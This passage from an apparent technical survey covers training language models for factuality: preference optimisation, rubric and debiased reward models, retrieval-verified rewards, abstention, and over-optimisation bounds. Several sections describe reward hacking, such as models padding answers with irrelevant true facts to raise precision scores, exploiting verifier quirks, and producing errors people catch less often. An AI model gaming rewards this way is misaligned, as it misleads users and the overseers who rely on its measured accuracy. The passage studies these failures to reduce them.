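| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with flipping | Margin only | Flipping and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
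| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Ordinary DPO made four of these five models less factual. Flipping helped all five, and adding the margin helped further for all but Gemma-2-9B. On a smaller Gemma model not in the table, the full method did slightly worse than no training, with a rate of 11.6% compared with 9.8%. The margin-only column may contain a copying error, because Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B have identical results there on all three reported measures.

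The margin may work without flipping because it gives almost no weight to misordered pairs, in which the winner is non-factual and the loser is factual. If the formula applies unchanged to these pairs, the margin changes sign and each pair's initial weight falls to about 0.00005. Flipping then adds a further benefit by making these pairs useful for training.

A larger weakness in the evidence for F-DPO is that GPT-4o-mini both assigned the training labels and scored the results, so a model could improve its score by learning to produce responses that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPT-4o-mini was given only the question and the response, with no documents, so it could check facts only against what it had learned in training. The labelling instructions also counted vague, incomplete and unverifiable responses as non-factual, so one label value covered "false", "not found" and "unhelpful". In one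 example, GPT-4o-mini gave a response 1 out of 10 for factuality because the response encouraged illegal hacking, and gave a refusal 9.

Tests outside the training data gave mixed results. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at choosing the single correct answer rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, while DPO lowered it to 47.2%. This result doesn't depend on the judge. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, factuality scores changed little for most models. Qwen3-8B, which had improved most in the main test, gave slightly more non-factual responses, up from 1.7% to 3.0%. The models already did well on AlpacaEval, so they had little room to improve.

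### Scoring criteria separately

In F-DPO, any detected difference in factuality outweighs every other quality. Rubric-based rewards instead give each quality a score and a weight. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, including accuracy, clarity and overstated certainty. Language models scored responses on 89 of these, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. The team estimated the weights from rankings that language models produced using the constitution, then adjusted some by hand.

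For the library, a developer might score support and clarity from 0 to 1 and give them weights of 4 and 1. The largest possible difference in clarity would then make up for a difference of only 0.25 in support. In the earlier model, style had no upper limit, so a sufficiently polished answer could make up for any lack of support.

Separate weights can also reveal biases. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted the reward to Gemma's rankings, sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. They replaced that weight with a penalty, and the trained models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like it.

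A rubric can also limit the bias a reward learns from preference labels if no criterion directly measures that bias. In one experiment, researchers added gender stereotypes to preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the stereotypes on to the models trained with them, while rubric-based rewards mostly did not. One criterion measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but no criterion recorded which group benefited, so the reward could not directly favour the stereotype. Similarly, if a rubric has no criterion for ornate prose, the reward can learn to favour it only through related criteria, such as clarity.

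These experiments do not test factual support. If a rubric grader cannot see the council report, its score for accuracy may depend on how convincing the answer sounds. Style would then influence the formula's support term as well as its style term.

### Testing the separation with RM-Bench

RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for reward models, tests whether a model can identify a correct answer when style varies. It covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each correct and incorrect answer appears in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. This gives nine comparisons for each original pair, grouped into three levels of difficulty.

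| | Incorrect answer concise | Incorrect answer detailed | Incorrect answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct answer detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B that scored 87.6% on easy comparisons, 70.6% on normal ones and 42.4% on hard ones. The hard score is below chance, and in those comparisons the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same at all three levels.

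The team then estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would affect the model's performance at each level, and used these estimates to reweight the data and retrain. Accuracy became 73.6%, 69.1% and 56.6%. It rose 14.2 points on hard comparisons but fell 14.0 points on easy ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

Converting the accuracies to log-odds roughly separates the effects of correctness and style. The log-odds for normal comparisons show the effect of correctness alone, which was 0.88 before reweighting and 0.81 afterwards. Half the difference between the easy and hard log-odds shows the effect of style, which fell from 1.13 to 0.38. The reward model therefore relied much less on style but became no better at recognising correct answers. A paper that reported only the hard score could make reduced reliance on style look the same as better recognition of correct answers.

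Wang and colleagues chose the weights using RM-Bench's splits, so some of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. RM-Bench also doesn't fully isolate style, because a concise version of an answer has to leave out some detail.

A developer can build a similar grid for factual support from the council report by writing one version with the correct year and one with the incorrect year, each in three styles that keep the claims the same. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine pairs. Besides testing the reward model on these pairs, the developer can check the language model by comparing the scores it gives them before and after training.

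### Removing style from a finished reward model

Relabelling is expensive, so some researchers instead try to remove a reward model's style preferences directly. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last layer of a reward model, where the score is a weighted sum $w^\top h$ of internal features $h$. They find the direction $C$ in which those features vary with an attribute such as length or confidence, and subtract part of it from the weights:

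$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

At $\lambda = 1$, scores no longer correlate with the attribute on the data used to find the direction. This can overcorrect if the attribute is correlated with quality. The weights in the earlier 100-pair example were 0.394 on support and 0.282 on style. If style has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with support, then $C$ is $(0.3, 1)$, and the edited weights are 0.284 and −0.085. The edit cuts the weight on support by more than a quarter and penalises good style. BiasReducer limits this damage by choosing a separate $\lambda$ for each attribute, subject to a cap on how much accuracy the model may lose on held-out preferences.

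The method picks which attributes to correct in a new set of responses without needing preference labels. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8%, while two methods that retrained the reward models reached 56.8% and 54.5%. Liu and colleagues then used one edited reward model to train Qwen3-4B. Its responses averaged 285 words, compared with 331 with the original reward model, and an independent judge found less sycophancy. These gains are useful but don't show whether the model made fewer false claims.

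Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, correct the reward model during its training. Their method, DIR, trains a small classifier $q$ to guess a style label $b$, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's internal features $H$. It then adds a penalty to the reward model's loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b_i \mid H_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b_j \mid H_i)\big]$$

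The first term uses the correct style label for each pair, and the second uses labels drawn from the whole batch. If the two labels are equally common and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 1.10. If it gives each label a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero. Unlike methods that reduce only linear correlation, the penalty can also detect nonlinear relationships between style and the features.

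It modestly reduced the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench, from 0.533 to 0.468. Preferred responses in the training data were shorter on average than rejected ones, so the original length bias did not come simply from longer responses being preferred more often.

Li and colleagues added false preferences for bold text and lists to the training data, amounting to about 2% of the pairs. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred bold text to the same text without bold 89.0% of the time, and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. Removing the false preferences from the data worked about as well, giving 49.0% and 52.5%.

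However, the model trained on the cleaned data scored 3.7 to 7.6 points lower than the ordinary one in every RewardBench category, while DIR improved scores in three of the four. The researchers conclude that removing biased examples harms the model. It's hard to see why removing so few false labels would do this much damage, so differences between training runs may explain part of the drop.

The closest test of factual accuracy was TriviaQA. When reinforcement learning started from Llama 3.1 8B, the model trained with DIR's reward answered 55.9% of questions correctly, compared with 49.0% for the one trained with a standard reward model. With a different starting model, the standard reward scored slightly higher, at 52.9% to 52.5%.

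Debiasing can stop a reward model from scoring 1985 higher because of the polished sentence around it, but only relabelling with the council report adds a training signal that favours 1987. Developers can combine the two approaches, using support labels for questions that someone can check and debiasing for the much larger number that no one has time to check.

### When the support labels are wrong

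Even a good verifier makes mistakes, and they add up when a rule requires every claim in a response to pass. If the verifier recognises 95% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a response with eight supported claims has only a 66% chance of passing. Random errors like these weaken the training signal but leave its direction mostly right.

Verifier errors are worse when they depend on style. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 30% of unsupported claims in polished prose and 10% in plain prose. Given one unsupported answer in each style, it will accept only the polished one 27% of the time and only the plain one 7% of the time. When the verdicts differ, the "support" label therefore favours the polished answer by almost four to one. Checking claims in a plain list reduces this risk, and developers can test for it by rewriting the same claim in several styles to see whether the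 verdict changes.

Such errors can go undetected even when verifiers largely agree. Huang and Chen compared their verifier's counts with those of a similar system that used Google Search. The counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims but only 0.82 for unsupported ones, and both systems could make the same mistakes.

Human annotators without sources have a similar problem, because they can judge only whether a claim sounds plausible. A labelling form should let them choose "could not check" and should record which document they used. The developer can then keep their ratings of helpfulness without treating their guesses about the year as evidence. Annotators who do have sources also need enough time to read them, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment did not have enough time.

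Cost limits how much anyone can check. Huang and Chen cite an estimate of $4 for human annotation of one response. They used 1,140 prompts in each round, so checking one response per prompt would have cost about $4,600 per round, and probably more because their responses were long. Checking only the claims on which two responses disagree would save money. A pair that differs only in the year of reopening would need one check. Fewer pairs may also be enough. After F-DPO training, 1.2% of Qwen2.5-14B's responses were non-factual with either all or half of the training data, but 5.0% were non-factual with a quarter of it.

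Checking claims one at a time also misses responses that mislead by combining true statements. Suppose an answer reads, "The council cut the library's budget in March 1985. The library closed later that month." If both statements are true, the answer has perfect precision, but many readers will conclude that the budget cut closed the library when a flood did. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that a binary factuality label cannot capture answers that are technically correct but misleading.

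A labeller can deal with some of these cases by writing down the conclusion a reader would probably draw and checking it as an extra claim. Here the extra claim is "the library closed because of budget cuts". If the council report gives the flood as the cause, it contradicts the claim, and precision falls from 1 to 0.67. Labellers will sometimes disagree about what an answer implies, so this judgement needs its own field and more than one labeller.

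## Rewards that check claims against retrieved evidence

A developer who wants accurate answers can have a program check each response against documents and turn the result into a reward, without asking anyone which of two responses is better. In each round of training, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, a search tool finds documents about what they claim, and a verifier, usually another language model, compares the claims with the documents. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Unlike labels on a fixed set of preference pairs, these checks always apply to what the current policy writes.

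### Evidence during training and at use

If the search tool can find the council report, a response that gives 1985 gets a lower reward than one that gives 1987, however well written it is. The report affects training only through this reward, because the model never receives it as input.

When a user later asks about another town, the model has no search, verifier or reward, so it still has to guess any year that is in neither its weights nor its prompt. A model that can search while answering has an advantage because the retrieved documents enter its prompt.

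In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of training and of adding retrieved documents to the prompt. They scored responses with VeriScore, which automatically splits a response into checkable claims, searches the web for each one and combines precision and recall into an F1 score. When Qwen3-8B wrote biographies from memory, it scored 39.9. Retrieved documents raised this to 84.4, while a training method based on checked claims raised it to 49.7 without documents. On FAVA, a broader set of factual questions, the documents added 2.0 points and the training 2.2. Retrieved documents seem to matter most for details about particular people, which a small model is unlikely to have stored.

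### How a model can game precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper that first appeared in August 2025, trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before giving a long answer. Their reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the search results support. The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, which is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. A badly formatted response earns −1.

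If precision is the only reward, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of support is higher than the response's current score. Suppose a model makes five claims about an obscure lawyer and two of them have support. Dividing supported claims by total claims plus one gives a score of 2/6, or 0.33. Deleting the three unsupported claims raises the score to 0.67, but keeping them and adding 20 correct statements about immigration law raises it to 22/26, or 0.85. The team saw similar behaviour in an early experiment. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

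A detail reward does not prevent this, because irrelevant facts also count as detail. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
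| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision and detail gave the highest precision but the lowest win rate. The researchers found that the trained model's answers contained true but general statements that had little to do with the question. They had also worried that a precision reward would make answers less detailed, but this one didn't. The extra 1 in the denominator may be why, since one supported claim out of one scores only 0.5, while nine out of nine score 0.9.

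With $\mu$ at 0.1, winning the comparison adds as much to the reward as 10 points of precision, which was enough to restore the win rate. The headline results come from the team's main model, whose reward uses only precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero.

The team first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 prompts, using the most precise of ten sampled responses to each. They then ran reinforcement learning on another 4,000 prompts, with four responses per prompt. VeriScore originally took about two minutes to check a response, so they rewrote it to run many steps in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds.

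DPO on pairs ranked by precision reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. Part of that difference comes from the relevance term, which had no equivalent in the DPO pairs. Online training on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so switching from DPO to online training may account for about a third of the improvement and the relevance term for the rest.

### One point for a response with no errors found

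Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a much simpler reward, which they call binary retrieval-augmented reward, or binary RAR:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction between } y \text{ and the documents} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on factual prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They collected up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance. During training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checked each response for contradictions with the eight most relevant passages. It judged the whole response at once instead of splitting it into claims, which made the check two to four times faster than VeriScore.

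Padding an answer no longer raises its reward, because correct statements about immigration law cannot make up for one false statement about the lawyer. But adding any other claim never raises the reward either, since each claim is another chance to fail. An abstention makes no claims, so it should always pass and receive at least as high a reward as any answer.

The KL penalty has to keep the model informative. A reward of 1 or 0 leaves the proportions between passing responses unchanged, so with a small β the result is close to the reference policy with the failing responses removed. Suppose correct answers and abstentions both pass, and the reference policy answers one question correctly 90% of the time, answers wrongly 8% of the time and abstains 2% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves 98% correct answers and 2% abstentions. If the rates on another question are 5% correct, 85%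 wrong and 10% abstentions, the result is 33% correct answers and 67% abstentions. No verifier removes wrong answers to a new question, but the model can learn to abstain when it is likely to be wrong.

This balance depends on the strength of the penalty. In one test, a coefficient of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative responses, while 0.003 prevented this. The main 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without this problem, so developers probably have to tune the coefficient for each model.

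The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other subjects, and the short questions came from PopQA and from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The last column averages the AlpacaEval preference score with the scores on nine other tests of general ability.

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | General ability |
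|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% | 61.6 |
| DPO, ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% | 61.2 |
| RL, judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% | 59.6 |
| RL, binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% | 62.2 |

Binary RAR gave the fewest errors, with almost no loss on other measures. The reward for overall quality made long answers less accurate, much as general preference data lowered precision in Huang and Chen's experiment.

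The comparison with VeriScore is less conclusive than it looks because the VeriScore reward, as Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it, had no relevance term. Experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suggest that omitting this term lowers the win rate. A fairer test would compare binary RAR with the reward for both precision and relevance. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training when the score on any general test fell by more than 10%, so the scores for general ability partly reflect when they stopped.

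A binary score was not enough by itself. Giving 1 when VeriScore was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise still lowered the quality of responses. Having the verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10 also lowered quality, because the model learned which styles the verifier preferred. Rewarding the share of claims without contradictions led to true but less relevant statements. The benefit seems to require both a binary score and a judgement of the whole response.

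### Remembering more or saying less

A model can make fewer errors by recalling more facts, making fewer claims or abstaining more often, but only recalling more facts helps a user who needs the missing fact.

To test the model's memory, Chen, Asai and colleagues told it to give its best guess instead of abstaining. Training barely changed its accuracy, which went from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA.

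The same model's PopQA results changed substantially when it could abstain. The percentages below are calculated from the reported error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions.

| PopQA responses | Before training | After binary RAR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 18% |
| Wrong | 71% | 27% |
| Abstained | 8% | 55% |

Nearly all the eliminated errors became abstentions, but correct answers also fell by about 2 per 100 questions. By the measure used earlier for abstention, the change is worthwhile if an error does at least about a twentieth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

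In biographies, the improvement came from making fewer claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model made about 16 fewer wrong claims. It could only have been this selective if its weights already contained some information about which claims were doubtful.

The reward for precision and relevance had a different effect. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0, so the model made slightly fewer claims overall. It may have recalled facts that it used to leave out, or it may have chosen facts that were easier to get right. We can't tell which from the study, because it counted claims but did not report how often the model abstained or how well it answered when it had to guess.

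### Rewarding facts inside the reasoning

Models that reason at length can make factual errors before they reach the answer, and can also reach a correct answer from false premises. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to correct this by splitting the reasoning into separate facts and rewarding the share that a knowledge base supported. The full reward is

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{fact}}$$

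The format reward is 1 or −1. The answer reward is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The fact reward lies between 0 and 1. If the fact reward is the same in each case, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being right is above two thirds, which is the threshold for an error penalty of $k = 2$.

The team tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 300 SimpleQA questions. Training reduced wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. That leaves 1.7% correct answers (five questions) both before and after training, so the whole improvement came from refusing more often.

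The results without some parts of the reward show what caused it.

| Reward | Wrong | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
| Format and final answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| All three, but refusals earn −1 | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |

Checking the facts in the reasoning did not reduce errors unless the reward also covered the final answer. When the reward covered both, the fact reward prevented another nine wrong answers out of 300. On a Chinese version of the test, however, adding the fact reward to the other two rewards raised wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%. A model can include true background facts in its reasoning and still guess the final answer, which may be why the fact reward helped so little.

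Ren and colleagues say the trained model learned the boundaries of its knowledge. The results fit that description only loosely, because a model that gets 2% of questions right could reduce its errors by refusing at random. On SimpleQA, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%, whereas with binary RAR on PopQA it rose from 22% to 40%. SimpleQA may be too hard to show whether a model of this size can identify the questions it can answer correctly.

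Effects on reasoning were mixed. The model's GPQA score fell from 40.9% to 36.9%, while another 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 37.4% to 42.4%. When the team instead averaged five sampled responses per question, both models improved, by 1.5 and 3.9 points.

### Teaching the model to mark doubtful steps

Retrieved evidence can also produce training examples instead of rewards. In calibration-aware generation, Luo and colleagues have a model reason through a question, then check each step with VeriScore. They label a step reliable if the share of its claims that are supported exceeds a threshold, and GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to leave out or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps. For the library, the step "the flood closed the library" might be labelled reliable and "it reopened in 1985" unreliable, so the rewritten answer would mention the flood but not the year.

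The model trains on the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer together. After training, it writes the labels without any search and uses them to decide what to include. A smaller model can then train on its own responses, with token-by-token guidance from a larger model trained in the same way.

The study compared the first, supervised stage of this method with both main rewards. Recall again compares the number of supported claims with a target, and the figures are averages over five question sets.

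| Training | Qwen3-8B precision | Qwen3-8B recall | Llama 3.1 8B precision | Llama 3.1 8B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Binary RAR | 62.7% | 76.2% | 62.6% | 81.0% |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8% | 73.1% | 70.4% | 79.0% |

Calibration-aware generation had the highest precision for both models. Qwen achieved this partly by giving less information, since its recall fell and the full method shortened its answers by 63%. Llama's recall rose by 11 points, but the two rewards raised it slightly more. These measurements separate precision from the number of supported claims, but they don't show whether either model could produce facts from memory that it couldn't before.

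The rewards did surprisingly badly in the comparison by Luo and colleagues. Binary RAR slightly lowered the share of correct claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies, from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas in the original study it raised the share from 24% to 54%. The two studies used different training prompts and scored claims with different models, and Luo and colleagues may not have found settings that suited the reward. Until someone explains a gap this large, the comparison is weak evidence that labelled reasoning works better than a well-tuned reward.

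The same study shows why withholding the whole response works poorly for long answers. Models trained to abstain lost so many supported claims that Qwen3-8B's average F1 fell from 65.6 to 30.2. Omitting only a doubtful detail, such as a year, would have kept the rest of the answer.

### Claims that the documents do not cover

Every method here depends on what the search finds. As with support labels, the hard cases are claims for which it finds no evidence either way, since these may be true or false. A reward for supported claims counts them all as errors, while binary RAR checks only for contradictions and accepts them all.

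Chen, Asai and colleagues gathered documents in a way that may leave even more claims unchecked. They searched the web using an existing response to each prompt, before the policy had written anything. If the policy then invents a detail on a subject that the existing response never mentioned, the saved pages may not cover it. When the documents are irrelevant to every response in a group, all the responses receive a reward of 1 and GRPO makes no update. This is safer than rewarding the wrong response, but the policy isn't penalised for the invented detail.

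Training can also increase the share of responses with errors that the verifier misses. Suppose 20% of a model's responses to a prompt are correct, 75% contain an error that the verifier catches, and 5% contain one that it misses. Removing the responses that fail leaves 80% correct and 20% with an undetected error. The overall error rate has fallen from 80% to 20%, but undetected errors have become four times as common, and the verifier detects none of the errors that remain.

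The errors that remain may also be harder for people to find. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied this with models that answer questions about images. The rewards compared each answer with a reference and did not use retrieval. Volunteers had 20 seconds to decide whether each statement matched its image. The researchers called an error obvious if at least 80% of volunteers caught it, and elusive if at most 40% did or if 60% did but took a long time.

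Reinforcement learning for accuracy alone raised one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the elusive questions from 32.7% to 56.8%. The team then showed 100 erroneous image descriptions from each version of the model to people, who caught 70% of the original model's errors but only 60% of the trained model's. The sample is small, but Wen and colleagues found a similar result when they trained models on human approval. Here, people caught fewer errors even though the reward was for correct answers.

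The proposed remedy is to penalise an error more when people tend to miss it. If $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $a$ is the share of people who judged the item correctly, the reward is roughly

$$R = C - \lambda\,(1-a)(1-C)$$

At $\lambda = 1$, an error that 80% of people catch carries an extra penalty of 0.2, and one that 20% catch carries an extra penalty of 0.8. During training, $\lambda$ rises when the average penalty exceeds a set budget and falls when it doesn't. Accuracy on elusive questions rose further, to 65.1%, and people caught 77.2% of the remaining errors. This works because the dataset contains the correct answer to every question. It would not help with a claim about the library that no available document covers, because the training program couldn't detect the error to penalise it.

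### When the policy learns the verifier's mistakes

If a verifier accepts some false claims because of how the model words them, training will favour that wording. This form of reward over-optimisation occurred with the 0-to-10 factuality rating, even though the verifier had access to documents. Retrieved evidence reduces the influence of style on the reward but does not remove it, because a language model still has to judge the claim against the evidence.

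Both main studies used different models to judge answers in training and testing, which should reveal a policy that has learned the quirks of one verifier. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained against Llama models, then tested with the original VeriScore models and GPT-4o. But the training and test versions of VeriScore both split answers into claims and search the web for each one, so they can make the same mistakes, such as accepting a false claim that many websites repeat. The researchers acknowledge this risk and say they did no human validation because of its cost.

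Checking only responses that earned a high reward would take less work. A person with access to good sources could look for errors in 100 such responses from before training and 100 from after. If 5 of the earlier responses and 20 of the later ones contained errors, the policy would probably be exploiting the verifier, even if the reward had risen throughout training.

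## When the trained model leaves the labelled responses

A fixed set of preference labels describes responses that an earlier model wrote. Training on these labels changes the model's responses, so the labels become a less reliable guide even if users keep asking the same questions. A verifier doesn't have this limitation because it checks each new response during training.

### A rare phrase with too high a score

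Suppose 1% of the labelled responses contain the phrase "as is well documented". The phrase adds nothing, and every response deserves a score of 0. The reward model scores the other responses correctly but gives those with the phrase a 2.

Chance alone can cause an error like this. Among 400 pairs, about eight will have the phrase in only one of the two responses. If labellers choose that response in seven of the eight, the best-fitting score gap is ln 7, or about 1.95. Indifferent labellers would choose it at least seven times out of eight only 3.5% of the time, but responses contain hundreds of rare phrases, so labellers will probably favour a few of them this strongly by chance.

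On the labelled responses, the reward model overrates by only 0.02 points on average. Training then multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{2/\beta}$. At β = 0.5 that factor is about 54.6, and the phrase's share of responses becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 54.6}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 54.6} \approx 36\%$$

The average overrating rises to 0.71 points. The reward model scores the policy's responses much higher than before, but they are no better.

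| | Share with the phrase | Average overrating | Coverage coefficient | Upper bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.02 | 1 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 7% | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.23 |
| β = 0.5 | 36% | 0.71 | 13.1 | 0.72 |
| β = 0.25 | 97% | 1.94 | 93.7 | 1.94 |

A test on held-out labels would barely detect the problem, because only 2% of pairs from the original model have the phrase in exactly one response. Among pairs from the model trained at β = 0.5, the figure is 46%.

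### Measuring coverage

The last two columns of the table measure how well the labelled responses represent the new policy's. If the labelled responses came from the reference policy, the *coverage coefficient* is the mean squared probability ratio:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

At β = 0.5, responses with the phrase become 35.55 times as likely and the rest 0.65 times as likely. The coefficient is therefore 0.01 × 35.55² + 0.99 × 0.65², or about 13.1.

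The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the reward model's average error on the new policy's responses to

$$\sqrt{C} \times \text{root mean squared error on the labelled responses}$$

The root mean squared error here is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 2^2} = 0.2$, so the limit is 3.61 × 0.2 = 0.72, just above the actual error of 0.71. The two are close because the policy moved towards the responses that the reward model scored wrongly. If some other 1% of responses, all correctly scored, had grown to 36% instead, the limit would still be 0.72 but the actual error would be 0.013. Optimisation makes a large error more likely because it moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, and some responses score high because the reward model overrates them.

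Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove the same bound for RLHF. Their coefficient includes the square root, so it would be 3.61 in this example. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, and halving the scores to fit that range gives a limit of 0.361 and an actual error of 0.355. Their full result adds terms for the limited number of sampled prompts and responses, and for the common practice of clipping extreme values when estimating the KL penalty. A change in prompts multiplies the policy factor by a second factor.

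The bound helps explain the problem but gives little assurance of safety. The coefficient is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the new policy's divergence from the reference. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of DPO designed to limit drift, but its divergence still reached about 30. The square root of the coefficient is then at least $e^{15}$, or about 3 million. For rewards between 0 and 1, this makes the bound uninformative unless the reward model is almost perfect on the labelled responses. Developers cannot calculate the model's error on those responses from preference labels, because the labels do not reveal the true scores.

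### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when further training raises the measured reward but no longer improves the responses, or makes them worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard early measurement of it. To avoid paying for human labels at every step, Gao et al. used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a smaller reward model on the gold model's preference labels, then trained a policy against the smaller model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising after the gold model's had stopped.

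According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues found over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, so it can occur without a separate reward model. Smaller policies often showed it more clearly, and penalising length did not prevent it. In another 2024 study, Yunhao Tang and colleagues found that online training also over-optimises but performs better than offline training for the same divergence. Both studies measured quality with reward models or judges, so they do not show how quickly factual accuracy declines.

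### Why DPO is exposed too

DPO has no reward model to exploit, but, as in the earlier example with three answers, its loss can let probability move to responses that nobody labelled. To show why, Nguyen and colleagues expand the loss for small values of $m$, the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m) \;\approx\; \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,m + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,m^2$$

The term in $m$ encourages a wider gap, and the term in $m^2$ limits it. If the current policy generated both responses, the average gradient of $m^2$ points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty. If the reference policy generated them, this holds only while the two policies are close. Suppose the probability of every labelled response halves. Every log-ratio is then −0.69 and every gap is zero, so the squared term is also zero and does nothing to restore the lost probability.

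For the same reason, a preferred response can become less likely during training. Suppose a model gives the library's reopening year as 1987 in 20% of its answers, 1985 in 20% and other years in 60%. Training on a pair with 1987 as the preferred answer and 1985 as the rejected one changes these shares to 10%, 1% and 89%. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 because the share for 1985 fell by a larger factor than the share for 1987, even though the model now gives the right year, 1987, half as often.

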